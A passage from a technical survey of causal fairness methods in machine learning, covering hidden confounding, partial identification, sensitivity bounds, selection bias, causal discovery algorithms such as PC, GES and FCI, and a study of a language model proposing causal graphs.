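5. Square the difference between each student's two predictions, and average over students.

The result is (1/n) Σᵢ (f(ε̂ᵢ) − f(ε̂ᵢ′))², where f is the predictor, ε̂ᵢ are student i's original error terms and ε̂ᵢ′ are the error terms from step 4. According to the paper, the worst case for two variables occurs at the largest correlation the analyst allows, so repeating the steps for a grid of correlation values gives a curve showing how unfairness changes with confounding.

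With more variables, the analyst must search over all the correlations at once, and setting each to its maximum may be impossible. For example, if one error term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated with each other. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use gradient ascent, which adjusts the correlations step by step to increase unfairness while keeping each within the limit. This search can stop at a local maximum and so understate the worst case.

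The researchers applied the grid method to the law school data and the search to the UK National Health Service's 2014 staff survey. The survey task was predicting employees' health from their satisfaction with job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. In both cases, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, levelled off, and rose again near the end of the correlation range. It stayed below the unfairness of two ordinary predictors, one using every variable and the other using all but race.

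That comparison uses two different measures of unfairness. For the fair predictor, unfairness is the change in its predictions when race changes. For the ordinary predictors, it is the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's on the real data. This distance involves no counterfactuals and does not depend on p, so the experiments do not show how confounding affects the fairness of ordinary predictors.

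A second problem is that confounding between the two scores should not have made the fair predictor unfair. Suppose race raises grades by 1 and has no effect on the exam, and the two error terms have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A regression that ignores the correlation estimates that each extra grade point adds 0.5 to the exam score and that race directly subtracts 0.5. Both estimates are wrong, but together they correctly imply that changing race changes the exam score by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The estimated error terms therefore stay the same when race changes, so the prediction does too.

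The same cancellation applies to the law school model, because race is independent of the error terms, arrows lead from race to both scores, and the noise is Gaussian. For any p between −1 and 1, the confounded model is equivalent to an unconfounded one that fits the data equally well and yields the same results when race is changed. The NHS graph also contains every possible arrow, so the argument holds for it too if each equation is flexible enough to include the terms of the earlier ones. The measured unfairness probably comes from numerical error and from the penalty on large weights that the researchers used when fitting the models. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that misspecification caused the initial jump in the law school curve and numerical instability caused the final rise.

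Confounding between the scores does matter if the fairness standard distinguishes between causal paths. An auditor looking for direct discrimination in the exam would find an effect of −0.5 in this example, although the true direct effect is zero. A hidden cause that influences both race and a score can bias even the estimate of the total effect.

### Partial identification

When the data don't determine a single answer, partial identification derives the range of answers compatible with them. Suppose applicants are split evenly between group 1 and group 0, and a lender approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. If nothing influences both group membership and approval, belonging to group 1 rather than group 0 raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points.

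If a hidden cause may influence both group membership and approval, the data constrain the effect much less. Had everyone belonged to group 1, the lender would have approved 60% of the people actually in that group and anywhere from none to all of the rest. The overall approval rate would lie between 30% and 80%. Had everyone belonged to group 0, it would lie between 20% and 70%. The effect could therefore be anything from −40 to +60 percentage points. This range is 100 points wide whatever the approval rates.

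*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) automates such calculations for larger graphs and for effects along chosen paths. A variable with finitely many values can respond to its causes in only finitely many ways, such as the four in the earlier coin example. Every causal model with a given graph therefore amounts to a set of probabilities, one for each combination of responses across the variables. A linear programme finds the largest and smallest unfair effects among the models that reproduce the observed data. Because it covers every such model, the range between these two values cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

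The user chooses a threshold, which is 0.1 in the experiments. A predictor passes if the whole range lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and fails if the whole range lies outside that interval. Otherwise, the data and graph are not enough to reach a verdict. The table shows four of the results on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true effects.

| Effect measured | True effect | Range from an earlier method | Range from PC-Fairness | Verdict from PC-Fairness |
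|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen paths, hidden cause, first group | 0.151 | – | −0.455 to 0.545 | Undecided |
| Chosen paths, hidden cause, fourth group | 0.055 | – | −0.460 to 0.540 | Undecided |
| Chosen paths, no hidden cause, everyone | 0.179 | −0.261 to 0.266 | 0.177 to 0.184 | Unfair |
| All paths, no hidden cause, second group | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 | Fair |

When there was a hidden cause, the ranges for the effect in all four groups tested had a width of exactly 1. This happens when the data determine one of the two probabilities being compared but leave the other anywhere between 0 and 1. Each range contained the true effect, but the method could not identify the one group whose effect was above the threshold.

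Wu and colleagues also tested eight groups in Adult, a census dataset on income. For six groups, their ranges were narrower than those from an earlier method by Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), but only one verdict changed. At the 0.1 threshold, four groups failed, one passed and three remained undecided.

Computation is another limit, because the number of possible responses grows very quickly with the number of causes. A binary variable with four binary causes has 65,536 possible responses. Wu and colleagues note that the programme only needs to represent the variables responsible for the ambiguity, such as those with a hidden common cause. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents an algorithm that can bound any counterfactual probability, including the separate direct and indirect effects of a protected attribute. Researchers who study agents also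 use bounds, for example on an agent's future behaviour.

### Limiting the strength of confounding

An analyst can narrow these ranges by assuming that hidden causes have limited strength. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) do this in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* for a graph with a protected attribute, background variables, mediators (variables through which the attribute affects the outcome) and an outcome. They allow hidden causes shared by the protected attribute and any of the other three, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues considered only confounding between the features.

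A number Γ ≥ 1 limits how unevenly a hidden circumstance can be distributed across groups. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2 and half of the people with a given recorded background belong to one racial group, a hidden circumstance can be between two-thirds and four-thirds as common in that group as among everyone with that background. The restriction disappears as Γ goes to infinity.

Schröder and colleagues split unfairness into a direct effect of the protected attribute, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious association through the background variables. They rewrite each component as a combination of quantities that the data determine and effects of single interventions, which they can bound using Γ. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case value of each component within a chosen limit.

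The researchers compared this network with an ordinary one and with one trained to be fair under the assumption of no hidden confounding. The table gives the ranges, averaged over five runs on synthetic data with a hidden cause behind the direct effect.

| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
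| Fair if there is no confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair under limited confounding | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Ordinary fairness training produced most of the reduction in the indirect effect, and allowing for confounding mainly helped with the direct effect. That improvement is uncertain because the standard deviation of the direct effect across runs was 0.05 for the second network and 0.02 for the third.

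Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates, with race as the protected attribute and the prisoner's history as the mediator. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust network predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true causal effects in these data, so this comparison cannot confirm that the robust network's predictions are causally fair.

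Sensitivity analysis can also strengthen a finding of unfairness. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit with a compliance threshold of 0.05. The auditors varied their measure of confounding strength from 0 to 1.5. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for unfairness never fell below the threshold and was still about 0.21 at the strongest setting. Hidden confounding within that range therefore could not account for the violation.

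### Selection into the dataset

Even without a hidden common cause, the way people enter a dataset can make the counterfactuals wrong. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine the common assumption that nothing in the model influences the protected attribute and that all noise terms are independent. Together, these imply ignorability:

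X(a) is independent of A, for every value a

where X(a) is the set of features a person would have if their protected attribute were a. Randomised trials guarantee this, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In the law school data, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have the same grades and exam scores as the women who applied.

Fawkes and colleagues doubt this, because some of those men might never have applied, or even attended college, if they had been women. In another of their examples, a disability halves the time a person can study. An applicant who does well despite the disability would probably have been exceptional without it, but the standard model treats them as equal to an average applicant without the disability. A predictor that is fair according to this model would give the disabled applicant too little credit.

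Selection can break ignorability even if it holds in the whole population, as it roughly does for sex at birth. Fawkes and colleagues prove that ignorability still holds after selection only under a strict condition. Each person's chance of being in the dataset, divided by the average chance for their sex, must stay the same when we imagine that person with a different sex.

The Adult dataset violates this condition. It includes everyone in the underlying census records who meets certain criteria, such as positive working hours and yearly earnings above $100. The average woman's chance of inclusion is about 0.48 times the average man's. A woman who meets the criteria is certain to be included, so for the same ratio to hold, her male counterpart would need an inclusion probability of about 2.1. Since no probability can exceed 1, no model with independent noise and no causes of sex can give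 the right counterfactuals for this dataset. Fawkes and colleagues point out that Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) used such models in their Adult experiments on path-specific fairness.

For the law school data, the same test would require a category of women of whom more than 75% are in the dataset, which is hard to establish. Even passing the test would not show that ignorability holds. Fawkes and colleagues argue that ignorability fails here because the decision to apply depends on grades and exam scores.

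A predictor that is counterfactually fair under one of these invalid models is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity, meaning that its predictions have the same distribution in each group in the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues exclude race from their formal analysis because they consider ignorability implausible for race even in the general population. A child's race is associated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood, all of which affect later outcomes.

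### Small errors in the records

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, treat selection as one of three data problems whose assumed size an analyst can vary. The other two are outcomes measured by an imperfect proxy, such as performance reviews used to measure an employee's quality, and policies outside the predictor that affect outcomes, such as the interest rate on a loan. Every fairness benchmark they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

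Their tool draws the problem as a causal graph and limits how large the problem can be, for example by capping the share of outcomes recorded wrongly or the share of the population missing from the data. It then uses the same finite set of responses as PC-Fairness to find the best and worst values of a fairness measure within that limit. The tool can handle counterfactual fairness, but most of the experiments test statistical measures that compare groups.

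One experiment used a predictor trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. When up to 5% of outcomes could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing, the upper bound on unfairness reached its maximum possible value. Limits this small can have such a large effect because error rates depend on small subgroups. For example, if women with high incomes made up 4% of the records, errors in 5% of the records could affect every record in that subgroup.

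These are worst cases, and errors concentrated in one subgroup may be unlikely. Fawkes and colleagues also ran the analysis on 14 datasets, using logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision trees. Demographic parity was more robust than measures that depend on true outcomes, which is expected because it uses only predictions and group membership. Measures that compare how often positive predictions are correct between groups were especially fragile when the recorded outcomes were biased.

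### Choosing the size of the violation

Someone has to decide how much confounding or recording error to allow for, and the right amount usually can't be determined from the data. The law school data, for instance, fit the confounded model equally well at any correlation, though the correlation could be determined if the model were linear and race affected the exam only through grades. Schröder and colleagues suggest choosing Γ using domain knowledge or heuristics based on the data, but their ranges are guaranteed to contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough. A company that wants its predictor to pass an audit has a reason to choose a small Γ.

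Researchers can instead report the smallest violation that would change the verdict, which was a distortion of 0.1 in the exam score example. Readers with different views of the evidence can then judge for themselves whether a violation that large is plausible, though this is hard when its size is expressed as a correlation between error terms or a value of Γ.

Extra assumptions can also make a range misleadingly narrow. *The Fragility of Fairness* illustrates this with the COMPAS data, which record only the reoffending that the authorities detect. Suppose every recorded offence is real and, among reoffenders of the same race, detection is unrelated to their other characteristics. The range for one error rate, the share of reoffenders whom the predictor labels low risk, then shrinks to a single number, because the detected reoffenders are representative of the undetected ones. If police watch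 some neighbourhoods more closely, that number may be wrong. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see which later assumption produces the result.

All these methods assume the arrows between recorded variables are known. An analyst who doubts an arrow could calculate a range for each plausible graph and take their union. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026), which trains a neural network to produce bounds without a new optimisation for each dataset, discusses this approach for two variables but notes that it is difficult to scale to larger systems. The union can also be too wide to support a verdict, since one graph may imply a large effect and another none.

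## Learning the graph from data for fairness analysis

A causal graph with many variables is hard to draw by hand. Valério and colleagues point out that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs. Causal discovery algorithms search among these graphs and use patterns in the data to rule most of them out. Fairness researchers often use the PC, GES and FCI algorithms.

### The PC algorithm

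PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, removes the connection between any two variables that are independent, then works out as many arrow directions as it can. Suppose the university in the graduation example records motivation U as well as race A, job J, study S and graduation Y. The true arrows are A→J→S→Y, U→S and U→Y. Suppose also that every variable has some random variation of its own, because PC can fail when one variable is an exact function of others.

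1. Connect every pair of variables. Five variables give ten connections.
2. Remove the connection between any two variables that are independent. Motivation is independent of race and of having a job, so eight connections remain.
3. Repeat the tests among cases that share the value of one other variable, then of two, and so on. Among students who work the same hours, race is independent of study and of graduation. Among students with the same study hours and motivation, job is independent of graduation. Five connections remain, and they are the right ones.
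4. Find the v-structures. Job and motivation have no connection to each other, but both connect to study. They were independent without holding study fixed, which would not be true if study were a link in a chain between them or their common cause. Both arrows must therefore point to study, giving J→S←U.
5. Direct any other connection for which one direction would create a new v-structure or a cycle. An arrow from graduation to study would create the v-structure J→S←Y, which the tests have ruled out, so the arrow is S→Y. An arrow from graduation to motivation would then complete a cycle, so the last arrow is U→Y.

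The result is a partially directed graph with four arrows and one undirected line, A−J, between race and job. That line is the most important connection for a fairness analysis, because race would have no effect on anything if the arrow pointed from job to race. As before, only background knowledge can rule out that direction.

PC assumes that the true graph has no cycles, that the recorded variables have no unrecorded common causes, that faithfulness holds, and that selection into the dataset has not distorted the associations. It also relies on the independence tests being correct. The tests are often wrong when data are limited, and PC never restores a connection it has removed.

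Hidden causes can make PC return a wrong graph even with unlimited data. If the university does not record motivation, job and graduation remain dependent in its data even when the analysis holds study fixed, because doing so makes job and motivation dependent, and motivation affects graduation. PC therefore keeps a connection between job and graduation, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that paid work affects graduation directly.

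### GES and FCI

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) scores each graph higher for fitting the data better and lower for having more parameters. It starts with no connections and repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it removes connections in the same way. Each step moves from one Markov equivalence class to another, so the output is again a partially directed graph. GES shares PC's assumptions about cycles, hidden causes, selection and faithfulness. Its usual score also assumes a particular form for the data, such as linear equations with Gaussian noise. If all the assumptions hold and there is enough data, PC and GES return the same class.

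Fast Causal Inference (FCI) begins like PC but allows for hidden common causes. Suppose a bursary affects students' grades, a tutoring scheme affects their exam scores, and grades and exam scores are associated. If grades influenced exam scores, the bursary would be associated with exam scores too, and if exam scores influenced grades, tutoring would be associated with grades. When neither association exists, grades and exam scores must have a hidden common cause, which FCI marks with a double-headed arrow.

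Often the data allow only a weaker conclusion. FCI can mark a connection to show that B does not influence A while leaving open whether A influences B or the two share a hidden cause. If motivation is left out of the graduation example, FCI could not determine the direction of any connection. It would also keep the connection between job and graduation, but a connection in FCI's output does not imply direct influence.

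Some algorithms return a single graph because they assume more. LiNGAM, for example, can determine every arrow if the equations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes.

PC and GES also leave arrows undecided in real datasets. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, ran GES on the Adult census data and got two connections without a direction, which left up to four possible graphs. One connection was between gender and occupation, and they compared a graph in which gender influences occupation with one in which occupation influences gender. They generated data from each graph and trained logistic regressions that left out various features. On data from the first graph, leaving out working hours and marital status widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by 0.15, though leaving out some other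 features narrowed it. On data from the second, every omission narrowed the gap.

This difference probably comes from the linear models that Monjezi and colleagues fitted to each graph, which may describe the data better with the arrow in one direction than in the other. The arrow's direction cannot explain the difference by itself, because a gap in true positive rates depends only on the data, and the two graphs are Markov equivalent, so they can generate exactly the same data.

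### Sorting features by whether the protected attribute influences them

With a partially directed graph, it may be unclear which features the protected attribute influences, and so which ones a counterfactually fair predictor can safely use. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort features into three groups:

- Definite descendants are descendants of the protected attribute in every graph in the class.
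- Definite non-descendants are descendants in none of them.
- Possible descendants are descendants in some graphs but not in others.

In the graph PC returned, motivation is a definite non-descendant of race. Job and study are possible descendants, because race influences both if the undirected edge between race and job is A→J and neither if it is J→A.

Zuo and colleagues prove a way to classify features without checking every graph in the class, which would be slow. It uses the paths from the protected attribute to a feature that have no arrow pointing back toward the attribute and no edge between non-consecutive variables. If there are no such paths, the feature is a definite non-descendant. Otherwise, the classification depends on the first variable after the protected attribute on each path. The feature is a definite descendant if the protected attribute already has an arrow to one of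 these variables, or if two of them have no edge between them. In all other cases, it is a possible descendant.

The condition about two unconnected variables is less obvious. Suppose the protected attribute is religion, which has undirected connections to neighbourhood and occupation. Neighbourhood and occupation are not connected to each other, and both influence income. If both influenced religion, they would form a v-structure, which the algorithm would have found. Religion must therefore influence at least one of them, and through it income. This makes income a definite descendant of religion, even though the directions of religion's connections to neighbourhood and occupation are unknown.

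Zuo and colleagues define two predictors. Fair uses only definite non-descendants, so it is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the class is right. FairRelax also uses possible descendants, which may improve accuracy but can make the predictor unfair. For the university, Fair would use only motivation, while FairRelax would add job and study hours, both of which race does in fact influence.

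The uncertainty about which features descend from the protected attribute disappears if nothing in the dataset influences that attribute. Every connection to the attribute must then point away from it. Suppose the attribute has an arrow to B, B has an undirected connection to C, and the attribute has no connection to C. An arrow from C to B would create a v-structure that the algorithm would have found, so the arrow must run from B to C. The same reasoning applies at each further step, so every feature is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant. Zuo and colleagues conclude that fairness is achievable "as if the true causal graph were fully known".

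This result covers only predictors that avoid descendants. It does not help an analyst who wants to use a descendant and cancel out the effect of race, as in the formula that recovered motivation from study and job. That requires the equations, which Zuo and colleagues leave aside. Avoiding descendants can also leave a predictor with few or no features. In both law school models that Russell and colleagues used, race influences grades and the exam score, so Fair would have no features and would give every applicant the same prediction.

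### Tests with correct and learned graphs

Zuo and colleagues first tested their predictors on simulated data. They generated 100 random graphs for each of four sizes, from 10 to 40 variables, and used linear equations to simulate 1,000 observations per graph. They derived the equivalence class from the true graph instead of learning it from the data, and added the correct direction of some undirected connections as background knowledge. They measured unfairness as the average change in a person's prediction when the protected attribute changed.

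An appendix reports the same test with classes that GES learned from the data. The table shows both sets of results for 10 variables.

| Features used | Unfairness, correct class | Unfairness, class learned by GES | Prediction error, correct class | Prediction error, class learned by GES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.264 | 0.621 | 0.616 |
| All except the protected attribute | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.637 | 0.631 |
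| FairRelax | 0.023 | 0.084 | 1.031 | 1.071 |
| Fair | 0 | 0.079 | 1.137 | 1.112 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 0 | 1.065 | 1.079 |

Fair was perfectly fair with the correct class, as the mathematics guarantees, but not with the learned class, because errors by GES led it to use some features that the protected attribute influenced. Its average unfairness was then 39% as high as that of a predictor that only left out the protected attribute, and between 32% and 44% for the larger graphs. FairRelax's unfairness more than tripled with a learned graph in the 10-variable test, although Zuo and colleagues describe its results as not much different.

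With learned graphs, Fair also lost much of its advantage over FairRelax. Their unfairness was almost the same, which suggests that errors by GES mattered more than the arrows it left undecided. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between simulations, partly because the protected attribute influenced almost every other variable in about 10% of the random graphs.

Background knowledge reduced FairRelax's unfairness when the class was correct. In another simulation with 10 variables, unfairness was 0.075 when the researchers supplied the direction of 10% of the undirected connections, 0.023 at 30% and zero at 100%.

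The researchers also ran GES on records of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the protected attribute and the assumption that nothing influences it. In the learned graph, sex had four descendants: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving these out of the predictor reduced unfairness from 0.76 to zero and raised the average error only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.51 grade points. But the researchers calculated the counterfactuals from a graph in the same learned class, so any predictor that used only non-descendants in that class was certain to score zero. The test therefore could not show whether GES had missed an effect of sex on some other feature.

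All these results assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias. Fair itself does not require linear equations, and Zuo and colleagues found the same pattern of unfairness in simulations with nonlinear ones.

### Bootstrapping the graph

A single run of GES doesn't show how much the graph would change if the data were slightly different. Valério and colleagues measure this with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples with replacement from the original data. Their method audits an existing classifier in four steps.

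1. Draw the bootstrap samples, 100 in most of their experiments.
2. For each sample, run a discovery algorithm called BOSS, which searches over orderings of the variables for the best-scoring graph. List every graph in the resulting equivalence class.
3. Fit a linear structural causal model to each graph and calculate what each person's features would have been with a different protected attribute.
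4. Give these features to the classifier. For each graph, calculate the share of decisions that change, then report the average and a 95% interval across the graphs.

They also measure how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when every graph agrees about the arrow and 1 when half of them contain it. The overall measure is the average of H over every arrow that appears at least once.

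One experiment used the COMPAS records of 6,150 black and white defendants. Without background knowledge, the 100 samples led to 57 equivalence classes containing 1,061 graphs in total. The researchers then ruled out arrows into race, age and sex, including arrows between them, which left 29 classes and 352 graphs. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without race as an input, and got the following results with the restricted graphs.

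| Classifier | White defendants whose prediction changes from "will not reoffend" to "will reoffend" if black | Black defendants whose prediction changes from "will reoffend" to "will not reoffend" if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7% to 42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7% to 37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8% to 28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2% to 28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5% to 29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4% to 41.7%) |

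Each percentage is a share of either the white defendants who the classifier predicted would not reoffend or the black defendants who it predicted would. The narrow intervals show that nearly all the learned graphs lead to the same conclusion. The intervals do not account for assumptions that all the graphs share, including linear equations and no hidden common causes. The interval for gradient boosting has no visible width, but a test set of 1,230 people is too small to determine the true share that precisely.

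The intervals also depend on how the method weights graphs. It gives every graph equal weight, so a bootstrap sample counts for more if its class contains more graphs. In the synthetic test described earlier, the reported totals imply that 91 samples led to a class of three graphs and 9 to a class of six. Those 9 samples supplied about 17% of the 327 graphs. An analyst could avoid this by giving each sample equal weight and dividing that weight among the graphs in its class.

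Wrong background knowledge can produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the assumptions are correct. The same synthetic test generated the protected attribute by a simulated coin toss, so the arrow between it and one of the features had to point towards that feature. Forbidding this arrow reduced the estimated share of negative decisions that would change from about 60% to 0.3%, with an interval from 0 to 4.8%.

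Entropy is not a reliable warning either, because it measures whether the graphs agree, and they can all contain the same wrong arrow. Valério and colleagues suggest that if entropy rises after an analyst adds a restriction, the data do not support the restriction. Yet on the Adult data, ruling out arrows into age, native country, race and sex raised the average entropy from 0.50 to 0.67. By this rule, the data would count against the assumption that occupation does not affect age. Valério and colleagues also give a better explanation, that the unrestricted algorithm had produced unrealistic arrows with high confidence.

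### Arrows between clusters of variables

Discovery becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows, because it requires more tests and each can go wrong. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) reduces the number of tests by learning arrows between clusters of variables instead of between individual variables. In a hiring example, one cluster contains gender and nationality, and others contain physical test scores, medical results and education. An arrow from one cluster to another means that at least one variable in the first directly influences at least one in the second.

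Chikahara aims for interventional fairness, which compares groups instead of individuals:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X = x))

Here X stands for features that a decision may legitimately use, such as physical test scores for a physically demanding job. This requirement is weaker than counterfactual fairness, as the rule Y = A xor U in the earlier coin example shows.

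To estimate what the predictions would be if everyone had the same value of the protected attribute, an analyst can adjust for the attribute's direct causes. But when the connection between the attribute and a neighbouring cluster has no direction, the analyst does not know whether that cluster is a cause.

1. Learn a partially directed graph over the clusters, using an algorithm called CLOC.
2. List every set of clusters that could be the direct causes of the protected cluster, adding further clusters where the adjustment needs them.
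3. For each set, estimate how much the predictions would differ between values of the protected attribute.
4. Train the predictor with a penalty on the largest of these differences.

Like Russell and colleagues' Multi-World Fairness, Chikahara's approach trains one predictor against several causal possibilities, but it penalises only the worst case instead of adding up the penalties from all the models.

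Grouping variables into clusters loses some information about independence. Suppose clusters X and Y both have arrows into cluster Z. Once Z is known, X and Y become dependent if they influence the same variable in Z, but stay independent if they influence two unrelated variables in Z. The arrows are the same in both cases, so CLOC also records which independences hold for each such group of three clusters.

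Chikahara tested the method on simulated data with 15, 30 and 45 variables in clusters of three, and compared it with two methods from 2024 that learn arrows between individual variables. With linear equations and 15 variables, its average unfairness was 0.060, versus 0.069 for both alternatives. With 45 variables, it was 0.020, versus 0.040 and 0.052, and prediction error was no higher. The growing advantage is consistent with larger graphs being harder to learn variable by variable. But across the 20 datasets with 45 variables, the new method's unfairness had a standard deviation of 0.036, so the ranking could easily differ on any one dataset.

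On a German credit dataset, unfairness was 0.065, compared with 0.082 and 0.151. Nobody knows the true causal model for these data, so Chikahara measured unfairness using a graph from earlier research.

The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that faithfulness holds between clusters, and that the clusters do not create cycles. For example, if education influences occupation and occupation influences income, putting education and income in one cluster creates arrows in both directions between that cluster and occupation. An analyst therefore needs to know something about the graph before choosing the clusters, although Chikahara reports that the method still worked in simulations where the clusters did create cycles.

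An analyst can also sometimes check interventional fairness without learning a graph. If nothing influences the protected attribute, as is usually assumed of race and sex, there are no causes to adjust for. If there are also no legitimate features to hold fixed, as in the main simulations, interventional fairness is the same as demographic parity, which can be checked directly from the predictions.

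### When discovery algorithms disagree

Another way to test a learned graph is to run several algorithms on the same data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran PC, GES and FCI on the Adult dataset and looked for directed paths from protected attributes to salary.

PC's graph had an arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES's graph was much sparser. It kept the direct arrow from sex to salary but had no directed path from race to salary. In FCI's graph, the only fully directed path from a protected attribute to salary started at marital status. The effects of race, sex and age were unresolved.

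These disagreements have different explanations. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so it needs more evidence to direct an arrow. An arrow from sex that appears under PC and GES but not under FCI may therefore depend on their assumption that there are no hidden common causes. PC and GES should agree with each other if their assumptions hold and there are enough data. Adult has tens of thousands of records, so a large difference between PC and GES suggests that some assumption is false, or that the independence tests or the score do not suit the data.

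Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared the graphs produced by four causal discovery algorithms with a graph that one medical expert had helped draw. The data covered 299 patients with heart failure, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The expert's graph connected 27 of the 78 pairs of variables. The table ignores the direction of the arrows.

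| Algorithm | Connections found | Of these, in the expert's graph | Expert's connections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| FCI | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 17 |

All four algorithms missed most of the expert's connections. With only 299 patients, independence tests often fail to detect weak relationships, so a missing connection is poor evidence that one variable does not affect another. The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard. It contains cycles, which these algorithms rule out, and Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that one person's judgement and the medical literature cannot establish every direction.

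The researchers then estimated the effect of gender on death under two graphs, the expert's and FCI's. The direct effect changed from −6.9 to +3.2 percentage points, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0. These reversals may be noise, since the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39 points. The roles of the other variables changed more clearly. Variables such as blood pressure carried part of gender's effect under the expert's graph, but under FCI's graph every variable except ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, counted as a source of spurious association. The study did not estimate fairness under the graphs from GES and LiNGAM, so it doesn't show how much the fairness results vary across all four algorithms.

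### Causal Cards

A report on the Adult data could easily turn "GES found no path from race to salary" into "race does not affect salary". Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card to prevent this. It accompanies a fairness finding when analysts pass it to auditors or managers, and records six things:

- the decision in question and the exact claim about fairness
- the graph or graphs behind the claim
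- the assumptions that could change the result, and any known omissions
- whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives
- whether the claim is stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- what the organisation did in response

The status applies to a single claim rather than a whole graph. On the Adult data, a direct effect of sex on salary would probably count as assumption-sensitive, since PC and GES found it but FCI could not confirm it. The card would also include a note that the dataset lacks data on inherited wealth, employer discrimination and unequal access to education.

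Zanna and colleagues argue that an organisation may still need to act when a claim is unresolved, particularly if people could suffer serious discrimination. They also argue that failing to find unfairness under one graph does not justify certifying a system as fair.

A card adds no evidence about the graph, and its usefulness depends on who fills it in. Zanna and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds for the three labels. A company could therefore label a claim stable by considering only alternatives under which it holds, although an outside auditor could at least see from the card which alternatives were missing. The Adult example demonstrates the format but does not test whether cards change anyone's decisions.

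### Asking a language model for the graph

Discovery algorithms treat variables as columns of numbers and ignore what the names mean. A language model can use the names, which might help with arrows whose direction the data cannot determine, such as the one between race and job. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, so newer models might do better.

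In their method, the model receives a list of variables with short descriptions, but no data, and proposes three complete causal graphs. A program ranks the graphs by simple criteria, such as having no cycles and a reasonable number of arrows. The model then merges the best two and edits the result, and the program removes any remaining cycles. The researchers compared this method with asking the model about one pair of variables at a time and with building the graph outwards from one variable to the next.

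On a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, the new method made the fewest mistakes, averaging 9.4 missing, extra or reversed arrows over five runs, compared with 13.0 for the method that builds the graph outwards and 17.8 for the one that asks about pairs of variables. Adding data, by also scoring graphs on their fit to 100 observations, improved accuracy on one of three test graphs and reduced it on the other two.

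The more accurate graphs led to worse conclusions about fairness. In the reference graph, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume, and the estimated effect is −0.57. None of the new method's five graphs contained this path, and in four of them sex had no outgoing arrows, so an auditor using any of those four would have estimated an effect of exactly zero. Across the three ways of querying the model, 12 of 15 runs led to a different verdict from the reference graph.

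Algorithms that used only the data had similar trouble with 100 observations. PC and two others found no path from sex to the test score. GES gave the right verdict for the wrong reasons. It found nine paths whose effects largely cancelled out, and its estimate for the true path had the wrong sign.

The logs show that the language model lost the effect of sex mainly in the editing step. All its initial graphs contained at least one arrow from sex, and four of the five merged graphs still did. The researchers then told the model to delete weakly justified arrows, and it deleted every arrow from sex in three of those four graphs. Editing also made the graphs slightly more accurate on average. The researchers suggest telling the model to keep arrows from protected attributes unless it gives a reason to remove them, but they have not tested this.

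## How incentive analysis depends on the diagram

Everitt and colleagues prove that incentives can be identified by testing which paths a causal influence diagram contains. These tests use no data or equations, so they cannot detect a wrong arrow or label in the diagram.

### Response incentives

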